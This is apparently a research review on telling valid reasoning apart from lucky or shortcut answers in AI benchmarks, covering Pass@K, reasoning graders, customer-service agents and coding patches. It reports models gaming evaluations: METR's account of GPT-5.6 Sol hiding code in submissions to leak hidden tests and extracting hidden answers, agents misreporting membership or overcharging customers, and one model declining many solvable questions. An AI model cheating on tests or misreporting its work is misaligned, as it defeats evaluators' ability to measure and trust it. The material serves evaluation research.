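Suppose a benchmark has 40 problems that a model solves with valid reasoning half the time, and 60 that it never solves with valid reasoning but guesses correctly 1% of the time. With one attempt per problem, it gets about 20 correct answers through valid reasoning and 0.6 by guessing, so about 3% of its correct answers lack valid reasoning. With 256 attempts per problem, it solves all 40 of the first group and guesses about 55 of the second correctly at least once. Pass@256 is therefore 95%, but the model never produced a valid solution for 58% of the problems counted as solved.

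The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular source of test problems, is especially vulnerable to guessing because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would score about 64% on Pass@1024.

Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter model had a Pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH, compared with 43.4% when they took its most common answer to each problem. They read solutions to problems where the most common answer was wrong and only one attempt was right, and found that about 30% of those solutions were flawed. They estimated that most of the gain from extra attempts was real, since Pass@256 would still be above 68% without the flawed solutions.

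Wang and colleagues studied the effect on AIME problems with openly available Llama and Qwen models. They compared Pass@N with Best-of-N, in which a separate scoring model picks one of the N solutions. Pass@N found many more right answers, but a much larger share of them came from flawed solutions. After people removed the flawed solutions, Pass@N's advantage was much smaller. Researchers sometimes treat Pass@N as the score that a perfect selector could reach, which can overstate how many problems have a valid solution to select.

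With Best-of-N, both the ordinary score and the human-checked score rose with more attempts, but a gap remained between them throughout. In one flawed solution, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer to an AIME problem, 245, without calculating anything. It only described what each step would involve, under seven headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes". The study did not include models trained to write long reasoning traces, so its rates may not apply to them.

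Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If a model writes *G* solutions to a problem and *D* of them meet both conditions, then:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the *G* − *D* other solutions) / (ways to choose K of all *G*)

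Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of *D*. If 5 of 100 solutions have the right answer and only one of those has valid reasoning, Pass@10 is about 42% and CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

The stricter measure requires an accurate grader, because many attempts also give the grader many chances to make a mistake. If a problem has 40 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of passing each one, there is an 87% chance that it passes at least one.

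### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning steps. Researchers disagree about how much this improves reasoning. Trained models usually do better on a single attempt, but the base model they started from often catches up on Pass@K when K is large. Some researchers concluded that this training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

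Wen and colleagues argue that the base model catches up partly through lucky answers. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are stronger evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended, so it cannot have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks that the base model could solve in a few attempts, and absent on a set with many physics problems.

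The grader was a language model with only 8 billion parameters. The team had it check each solution several times, and the trained model still scored well when solutions had to pass every check.

Rewards for correct answers can favour valid reasoning when valid solutions reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that 30% of the solutions have valid reasoning, and that valid solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. On average, valid solutions earn 0.49 more than this and flawed ones earn 0.21 less, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

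Rewarding right answers favors valid reasoning only on average. A flawed solution with the right answer earns the full reward, 0.59 above the group's average, so training reinforces it as much as a valid one. If every solution in the group has the right answer, all the rewards are equal and training doesn't favor the valid ones. In the team's training run, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose steadily from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

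Mang and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-4B trained on answer rewards still took unsupported "miracle steps", and they suspected that it had memorized some of the answers. To test this, they had it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems where it had taken a miracle step and for 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws. This fits memorization but does not prove it, since some of those answers may have been easier to guess.

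The team then tried rewarding the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B on these scores instead of answer rewards and kept the other settings the same. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem:

| Training reward | Pass@1024 | Pass@1024, valid solutions only |
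|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marking-scheme score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The 57.9% is lower than random guessing would score, so Pass@1024 means little on AIME unless someone checks the reasoning. Of the problems each model "solved", the share with no valid solution fell from 54% to 25%.

Across the test solutions, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored the conditions for an operation fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give more opportunities for small errors. The improvement would therefore look larger under the minor-error rule than under the strict rule.

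Gemini 2.5 Pro shaped the reward and also judged which solutions were valid. The team compared its verdicts with human labels and found no bias towards the newly trained model, which makes the result more credible. They did not test whether Gemini's direct scores, without marking schemes, would have worked as well. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the newly trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks.

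The results of Mang and colleagues are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training on rewards for correct answers, while Mang and colleagues compared such rewards with a reward for reasoning. Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning and still leave many flaws that rewarding the reasoning directly would remove.

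## Rates found in code and agent tasks

A mathematics benchmark compares the model's answer with a reference answer, but a coding benchmark usually runs the model's code against tests. A benchmark for agents, which are models that act through software tools, often checks the end state, such as whether the agent cancelled the right order.

A model can pass such a check and still be wrong in three ways. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list.

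- Weak tests: the code returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, but every test uses positive numbers, so nothing catches the bug.
- Flawed reasoning: the model writes that Python sorts lists from largest to smallest, so it will take the first item. It then writes code that takes the last item, which works.
- Forbidden conduct: the instructions tell the model to write the function itself, but it finds the reference solution in a hidden folder and copies it.

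The second label should cover only flawed reasoning and forbidden conduct. Code with a bug that the tests miss is a wrong answer, and the remedy is better tests. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions EvalPlus, which generates many extra test cases for existing benchmarks. Weak tests, like any lenient answer checker, can inflate the right-but-flawed rate.

One response can have more than one of these problems. A model that reads the hidden tests and writes code that returns only the expected outputs has broken the rules, and its code is wrong for every other input. Code can also pass good tests but be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, as the next section discusses.

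### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem is a real issue from an open-source Python project. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its change must pass all of them, including those that check that the rest of the program still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. The tests for 35.5% of the problems accepted only a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`,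 a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that were not in the description.

The engineers audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a model that had never seen the problems could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

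Some models had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning trace that the project had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

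Overly strict tests therefore affect both labels. They put correct, well-reasoned code in the cell for wrong answers with valid reasoning. They also favour solutions that rely on memory, because a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function names the tests require. Under the tested-ability rule, many of those solutions would count as right answers with flawed reasoning.

### Flawed reasoning behind working code

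Zhang and colleagues collected reasoning traces and code from three models of late 2024 and early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model attempted 230 Python functions from a benchmark called CoderEval and 111 requests for new features from the original SWE-bench, which gave 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code. Adding up the counts for each model gives:

| | Reasoning correct | Reasoning flawed | Total |
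|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests passed** | 185 | 25 | 210 |
| **Tests failed** | 56 | 757 | 813 |
| **Total** | 241 | 782 | 1,023 |

Final-answer accuracy is 20.5% and joint accuracy is 18.1%. The right-but-flawed rate is 11.9% (25 of 210), with an ordinary 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. The paper also states that correct reasoning led to faulty code in 18.5% of cases, but its own counts give 23% (56 of 241).

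The 11.9% is a combined rate for three models that differed widely. Gemini had flawed reasoning behind 18 of its 62 passing programs, o1 behind 7 of 71 and DeepSeek-R1 behind none of 77. All 25 cases came from CoderEval. Only 15 of the SWE-bench attempts passed, too few to say much about that kind of task.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning labels on CoderEval match its test results suspiciously well. All 70 programs that passed were labeled as having correct reasoning, and all 160 that failed were labeled as having flawed reasoning. The other two models had 37 exceptions between them. It seems at least as likely that the annotators let the test results guide their labels as that DeepSeek-R1 followed its plans unusually closely, since it wrote faulty code after correct reasoning 14 times on the SWE-bench tasks.

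They certainly could have done so for the failed programs, because they saw the error messages and a reference solution. Four experienced developers labelled 262 of these failures (kappa 0.82), and four less experienced people labelled the rest (kappa above 0.7). These kappas measure agreement on what was wrong with the reasoning. The paper describes no such procedure for the 210 programs that passed and gives no agreement figure for them, although the 11.9% depends entirely on how those programs were labelled.

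The rule is also broad. Zhang and colleagues attribute 53.6% of the problems in the failed traces to the task itself, mostly unclear requirements or missing context. One task asked for a function to remove "the trailing" path separator from each string in a list. The model planned to remove all separators at the end of a string, but the tests required removing only one. A grader could reasonably call the model's reading valid, which would move the trace from the flawed column to the correct one. The rule also penalises redundant steps, which the strict rule for mathematics would allow.

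A flawed reasoning trace probably matters less for code than for mathematics. In mathematics, an invalid method such as averaging two sides of a triangle can give the right length in one problem and the wrong length in the next. A working program is itself a general method, so if the tests were good enough to show that it works, it will keep working on new inputs even if the model explained it badly. The flawed explanation can still mislead a programmer who relies on it to change the code later.

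On their own, the three models caught only 0.6% to 8.8% of the flawed traces on CoderEval. Zhang and colleagues then set up a debate in which one model attacked the reasoning, another defended it and a third decided. This raised the share caught to between 29% and 44%.

### CodeRQ-Bench and its labels

*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark that tests graders on reasoning about code. It reuses DeepSeek-R1's traces from the study by Zhang and colleagues and adds two datasets of traces from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

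| Dataset | Task | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | Write a function | 70 | 160 |
| SWEbench-RE | Add a feature to a project | 21 | 90 |
| ClassEval-RE | Summarise what code does | 112 | 27 |
| DebugBench-RE | Decide whether code has a bug | 153 | 99 |

Three experts independently labelled every trace in the two new datasets, then discussed their disagreements. They checked whether the model understood the code, analysed it correctly, reached a supported conclusion and avoided contradicting itself. Each check had specific rules. For example, a summary must not describe functions that the code lacks, and an analysis of a buggy program must mention every bug that affects its behaviour.

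Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for ClassEval-RE and 0.95 for DebugBench-RE, both higher than the figures for olympiad proofs. Concrete rules probably helped, as did fairly short programs whose behaviour anyone can check. The experts also revised ambiguous rules as they worked and relabelled the affected traces. Neither kappa covers the two older datasets.

The counts in the table cover right and wrong results together, so they are not right-but-flawed rates. In DebugBench-RE, 39% of *all* traces have flawed reasoning. The right-but-flawed rate can be roughly estimated because Li and colleagues also measured how well graders' scores predict whether the model's verdict was right. One measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, equals the share of right verdicts if a grader scores at random. The two graders closest to random got 0.84, so about 84% of the verdicts, or 211 of 252, were probably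 right. Since 153 traces have valid reasoning and 99 have flawed reasoning, between 58 and 99 of those 211 right verdicts would have flawed reasoning, a rate of 27% to 47%.

Such a high rate is unsurprising for this task. Half of the programs have a bug, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. If a model finds only one of a program's two bugs, its verdict is right but its reasoning fails.

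In the two code-writing datasets, by contrast, no DeepSeek-R1 program passed its tests with flawed reasoning, according to the counts Zhang and colleagues published. In CoderEval-RE, the reasoning labels match the test results on all 230 items, so a grader could get a perfect score there by running the tests and ignoring the reasoning.

### Five causes of grader mistakes on code

Li and colleagues tested three graders, ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, on CodeRQ-Bench. All three were developed for other kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic. The graders made 1,069 mistakes, passing flawed reasoning 709 times and failing valid reasoning 360 times.

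If each grader judged all 732 traces once (376 flawed and 356 valid), the pooled sensitivity is about 37% and the pooled specificity about 66%. These add up to 103%, compared with 100% for a grader that flags traces at random.

GPT-5.2 compared each grader's output with the human label, explained the mistake, and sorted the explanations into five groups, which can overlap. People reviewed 65 cases and accepted the explanation in 61. The percentages below are the share of mistakes that fall in each group.

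| Cause | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| No check of technical claims | Graders approved a plan to reset Python's logging with a function meant only for shutting a program down | Flaw missed (85%) |
| Ambiguity ignored | A task did not name the settings to change, and graders approved a plan that invented three | Flaw missed (77%) |
| Step scores badly combined | A grader rated 16 of 18 steps fully correct but failed the trace because two headings scored zero | False alarm (75%) |
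| Comparison with the grader's own answer | The grader made the same unsupported guess as the model about what "silenced" arguments are | Flaw missed (97%) |
| Code misread | A grader failed a correct plan to split a version number at its dots and turn the parts into integers | False alarm (91%) |

GPT-5.2 had to treat the human labels as correct, which matters most for the ambiguous tasks. In the example with the invented settings, the model could not have learned which settings the project needed. It should arguably have stated its assumption, but it is debatable whether its reasoning was wrong or the task was impossible.

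Li and colleagues used these findings to build their own grader, VERA. It searches the web to check technical claims and gives the reasoning a score from 0 to 1. It then estimates how ambiguous the task is (*a*) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (*h*), both from 0 to 1. If *a* is at least 0.4 and *h* is below 0.5, VERA lowers the score by *a* × (1 − 2*h*). A score of 0.56 on a task with *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2 would fall to 0.26.

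VERA gave a valid trace a higher score than a flawed one 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The best of six other graders reached 57% to 68%. Most of VERA's advantage came from the web search. Without it, the figure for SWEbench-RE fell from 64% to 48%. The team chose the 0.4 threshold using the same four datasets, which may slightly inflate VERA's results. But VERA ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current one might do considerably better.

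### Customer-service agents that break the rules

An agent's conduct is easier to judge than its reasoning because its messages and actions are recorded. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use Procedure-Aware Evaluation to check this record against the rules the agent was supposed to follow. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Success on the benchmark is judged mainly by the agent's actions and the final state of the database.

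A grading model, GPT-5, then read the policy and the full conversation and answered six questions:

- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Policy faithfulness: did it describe the policy accurately?
- Execution consistency: did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Data faithfulness: did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Intent: did it respect what the customer wanted?
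- Questions: did it answer the customer's questions or explain why it could not?

Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The gate multiplies all six by the benchmark's own result:

Gated success = task success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data × intent × questions

A single failure makes the product 0. Gated success is therefore a form of joint accuracy based on rules of conduct instead of rules of reasoning. The share of successes that fail the gate corresponds to the right-but-flawed rate.

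| Task and agent | Success | Gated success | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored 0.68 on ordinary success and Kimi 0.61, but after gating Mistral scored 0.16 and Kimi 0.27. A company that chose between them by task success would have picked the agent that broke the rules more often. Gating also lowered consistency. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts at a retail task 58% of the time, but did so without breaking a rule in any of them only 24% of the time.

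Some of the violations would be expensive. Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69. Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm. In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human agent. The benchmark counted this as a success because GPT-5 had made the right lookup and left the database unchanged.

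Other violations were much milder, such as transferring a customer unnecessarily or leaving out an exception when describing a rule. The gate counts all violations equally, so it gives a high rate that mixes serious and trivial faults, as the strict rule for mathematics does.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the grader had flagged and confirmed 124, which measures the grader's precision. A separate check of 150 randomly chosen assessments confirmed 89%. Neither check measures how many violations the grader missed, because nobody reviewed the successes it had passed.

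The airline figures imply about 200 conversations per agent. GPT-5 succeeded in roughly 120 of them, and the reviewers confirmed violations in 30 of these successes (25%). If the grader missed violations in one in ten of the 88 successes it did not flag, the true rate would be about 32%. The comparison between agents is less reliable because GPT-5 was both the grader and the agent with the fewest violations. If it missed a larger share of violations in its own conversations, the check of flagged cases would not have revealed this.

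The review also found faults in the benchmark. In one conversation, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered to book a new one instead. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have recorded a failure because the database had changed.

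Even a perfect version of this method would grade only conduct, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect an agent that reaches the right result through flawed inference. For example, an agent might refuse a refund because it misread the purchase date, when the policy ruled out the refund for another reason. If it mentioned neither the date nor the reason to the customer, it could pass all six checks. To catch this, an evaluator would have to grade the reasoning trace as well.

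### Successes reached by exploiting the scoring

Agents can also succeed by attacking the test itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model cheats on the longest tasks, its time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts.

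In June 2026, METR (2026) reported this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software.

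| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The figure of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

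Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Counting the cheating as success gives 70%, which is ordinary final-answer accuracy. Counting it as failure gives 50%, which is a joint accuracy under a rule against cheating. Discarding the 20 cheating attempts gives 50 of 80, or 62.5%.

The 50% figure measures how often the model does the task as instructed. It may understate what the model could do, because some of the 20 tasks might have been within its ability. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but a model may well cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

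This applies only to cheating that METR detected. Any cheating it missed would still count as success and make the 11.3 hours too high. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. METR also warns that a later model with a lower rate might only be better at hiding its cheating.

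## What the rates predict about later failures

An agent that copies its answer from a hidden folder will fail when there is no such folder. Many people similarly expect that a right answer with flawed reasoning is more likely than one with valid reasoning to be followed by a failure, either on a new case or when someone uses the output. This expectation is a large part of the case for paying for a second label for reasoning validity. Averaging two sides of a triangle fits the claim, but such cases may not be typical.

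### How to test the claim

A fair test starts with items that a model answered correctly, since a wrong answer is already a warning. Graders use a stated rule to label the reasoning on each item as valid or flawed before anyone knows about later failures. The evaluator then counts the later failures in each group and compares the groups among items of equal difficulty.

The study design depends on the kind of failure the evaluator has in mind. If the solution is a program or a formula, the evaluator can track whether each one fails when someone uses it. But a model that gets a new question does not reuse its earlier solution, so the label on that solution is only evidence of how the model tends to handle such questions, and one solution is a small sample. It is better to collect several solutions to each question and check whether the model fails more often on variants of the questions where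 more of its right answers had flawed reasoning.

The new cases must also be ones where the flawed reasoning gives a wrong answer. If the hypotenuse is 10 and one leg is 6, the other leg is 8, which is again the average of the two given lengths, so a model that averages them would pass that variant too.

Difficulty matters because hard questions produce both more flawed reasoning and more later failures. In this invented example, a model has answered 200 questions correctly and then tries a variant of each:

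| | Valid reasoning, later failures | Flawed reasoning, later failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy questions** | 6 of 120 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| **Hard questions** | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| **All questions** | 18 of 150 (12%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The reasoning label doesn't help predict later failures if an evaluator already knows which questions are hard. Among easy questions, flawed and valid solutions have the same failure rate, and the same is true among hard ones. The overall rate in the bottom row is more than twice as high for flawed solutions only because 60% of them are to hard questions, compared with 20% of the valid ones.

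One way to measure difficulty is to count how often other models answer the original question correctly. The tested model's own failures on the variants can't be used for this, because they are what the label is supposed to predict.

The test also has to be fairly large. With 30 hard questions in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −25 to +25 percentage points, so the example could not rule out a substantial effect. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 185 hard questions per group.

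Grader errors make a real difference in later failure rates look smaller. In the expert-labelled sample from the solution-hacking study, about 66% of the solutions that the judge panel flagged were truly flawed, and so were 20% of those it passed. Suppose that flawed solutions lead to later failure 30% of the time and valid ones 10% of the time. The flagged group would then fail about 23% of the time and the passed group about 14%, so the measured gap would be about 9 percentage points instead of the true 20.

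A search of research papers found no study that runs this test, and none that links reasoning labels to recorded failures in deployment. The search did not cover companies' own records or news reports, so someone may have done this work. Each of the studies below includes some parts of the test.

### Synthetic problems with exact labels

The most reliable labels come from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems in which every quantity has a name and a known definition. A typical problem is to find the number of manatee organs in each salt marsh, given how many manatees live there and how many organs of each type a manatee has. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities, has correct arithmetic and leads to the quantity in the question.

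The team trained small, 124-million-parameter models on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. One model learned from valid traces, while others learned from traces that the team had partly shuffled or taken from unrelated problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
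| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

(A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.)

The model trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace. It still answered most familiar problems correctly, but its accuracy collapsed on longer ones, as the claim would predict. The model trained on 10% shuffled traces also never wrote a valid trace, yet it did as well on the longer problems as the model trained on valid traces. A grader checking the traces behind correct answers to familiar problems would have marked every one invalid for both models, and so could not have told which model would fail on longer problems.

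This compares different models, but the claim is about different answers from the same model. Results from the model trained on valid traces come closer to testing the claim. That model's right answers nearly always had valid traces on familiar problems, but 31.6% had invalid traces on the hardest ones. Over the same range, its accuracy fell from 100% to 58%. Flawed reasoning and failure both became more common as problems got harder, as in the invented example. The published figures do not show whether the two are linked at a given difficulty.

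iGSM would be a cheap place to find out. A program could take a problem that the model had answered correctly, change the numbers while keeping the number of operations the same, and check every trace without human graders.

### Asking the same question in a different way

Other researchers alter the wording of existing benchmarks. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 677 GSM8K problems and a reworded version of each. They either swapped the characters' names or changed how the numbers were written, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". The models got the original right and the reworded version wrong on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems.

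That is the outcome a fair test needs, and the rewording should barely affect difficulty. But the reasoning behind the original right answers was not labeled. The rates are also surprisingly high for such small changes. Rewriting the numbers flipped 39.6% to 63.1% of answers. It would be worth checking how many of those flips were failures to read the number or format the answer, since a reasoning label could hardly predict them.

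*PHANTOM RECALL* tests models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that look similar but have different answers. The best of 11 models were almost perfect on the original puzzles and did much worse on the variants, mostly because they repeated the stock solution. This is a problem for the claim that reasoning validity rates predict later failures, because a stock solution can be valid for the original puzzle. A grader would have no reason to flag it, and the model would still fail the variant.

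In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Some questions had typos, missing words or extra spaces. GPT-5 scored each reasoning trace from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness, clarity and how well it justified the answer. Higher scores were associated with right answers on all six benchmarks. If the published coefficient is a change in probability, as in the team's other regression, a trace that scored 10 points higher was about 11 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer.

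This link is between the reasoning and the answer in the *same* response, so it doesn't show that the score predicts a later failure. The scores were also not independent of the answers, because the judge's prompt included the correct answer. The team had removed the model's final answer from the trace, but the judge could often have inferred it from the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues showed how much a reference answer can sway a grader.

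The altered questions lowered the average reasoning score by 2 to 3 points and accuracy by 2.4 points, from 93.0% to 90.6%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects a model from typos only when the typos leave the reasoning intact. That could be true, but the figures would be much the same if a judge had the correct answers and marked down reasoning that led to wrong ones.

The data for a better analysis seem to exist already. The team could take the unaltered questions that Claude answered correctly, group them by reasoning score, and count how often Claude failed the altered versions in each group.

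### Forbidding the shortcut

Ren and colleagues studied what happens to correct answers when models are told not to use shortcuts. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro competition-level and HLE questions under five sets of instructions. Four of these sets discouraged shortcuts in different ways and let the model decline if it could not solve the problem rigorously. The fourth column below is the difference between final-answer accuracy and joint accuracy.

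| Instruction | Final-answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Right but flawed, share of all items | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| State the grading rule, allow legitimate enumeration | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| List the forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Show that the answer is necessary or unique | 37.6% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
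| Plan the derivation first, mark any guesses | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instruction, final-answer accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, but joint accuracy fell by only 3.4. The number of right answers with flawed reasoning fell by about 70%, while the number with valid reasoning fell by about 10%. So the reasoning label helped predict which answers would stay right when the rules changed. Just listing the forbidden shortcuts removed about half of the right answers with flawed reasoning, without lowering joint accuracy.

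Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive these answers properly, forbidding shortcuts would have raised joint accuracy. It did not do so on the hardest questions, but on some competition-level questions joint accuracy rose, from 51.9% to 56.2% in mathematics under one instruction and from 52.4% to 64.3% in chemistry under another. The chemistry set had only 42 solutions, so its gain amounts to five. In those cases the models had evidently taken a shortcut on some problems they could solve without one, so a flawed solution was weak evidence that they lacked the ability.

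Most of the 3.4-point fall came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose joint accuracy fell by 8.2 points under the strictest instruction, compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for Gemini. Claude declined 23.5% of the questions, apparently including many that it could solve with valid reasoning.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about later failures. The instructions and the judges use the same definition of a shortcut, so a model could improve its figures by wording a guess more like a derivation. More importantly, the experiment measures how much correct answers depend on shortcuts, not whether the shortcuts would stop working. The numerical search that found six consecutive primes would find another six just as well, even if a model declined to answer when it was forbidden to use that search.

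### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Outcomes in software are closer to real use, because someone has to accept a change before it goes into a project. METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches as they would any proposed change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. However, they were making hypothetical decisions, because the patches would not actually be merged.

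Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the corrected figure is 50%. After this correction, about half of the agents' test-passing patches still would not have been merged. Across all tasks, including those where the agent's patch failed the tests, the benchmark score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the corrected merge rate.

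The correction is reasonable but imprecise. With 47 patches, an ordinary 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected 50% in the example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse by comparison.

The agents were from 2024 and 2025, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR does not take the result as a limit on what agents can do. The result does show that passing a benchmark's tests is weak evidence that a project would accept the code.

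The maintainers saw the patches but not the reasoning traces, so their rejections are not evidence about reasoning. They rejected some patches because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. In the two-label table, these are wrong answers that the tests missed. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, problems that can occur even when the reasoning is flawless. A rejected patch also would not necessarily fail in use, since untidy code often works.

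Someone who hasn't seen the maintainers' decisions could still use these patches for a fair test by labelling the traces behind the 265 that passed. The main obstacle would be the small number of flawed traces. If about 12% had flawed reasoning, the rate Zhang and colleagues found for older models' passing code, there would be only about 32, and the difference in rejection rates would be uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way.

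### Agents that fail consistently, and agents that don't

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because nothing crashes and the run looks complete.

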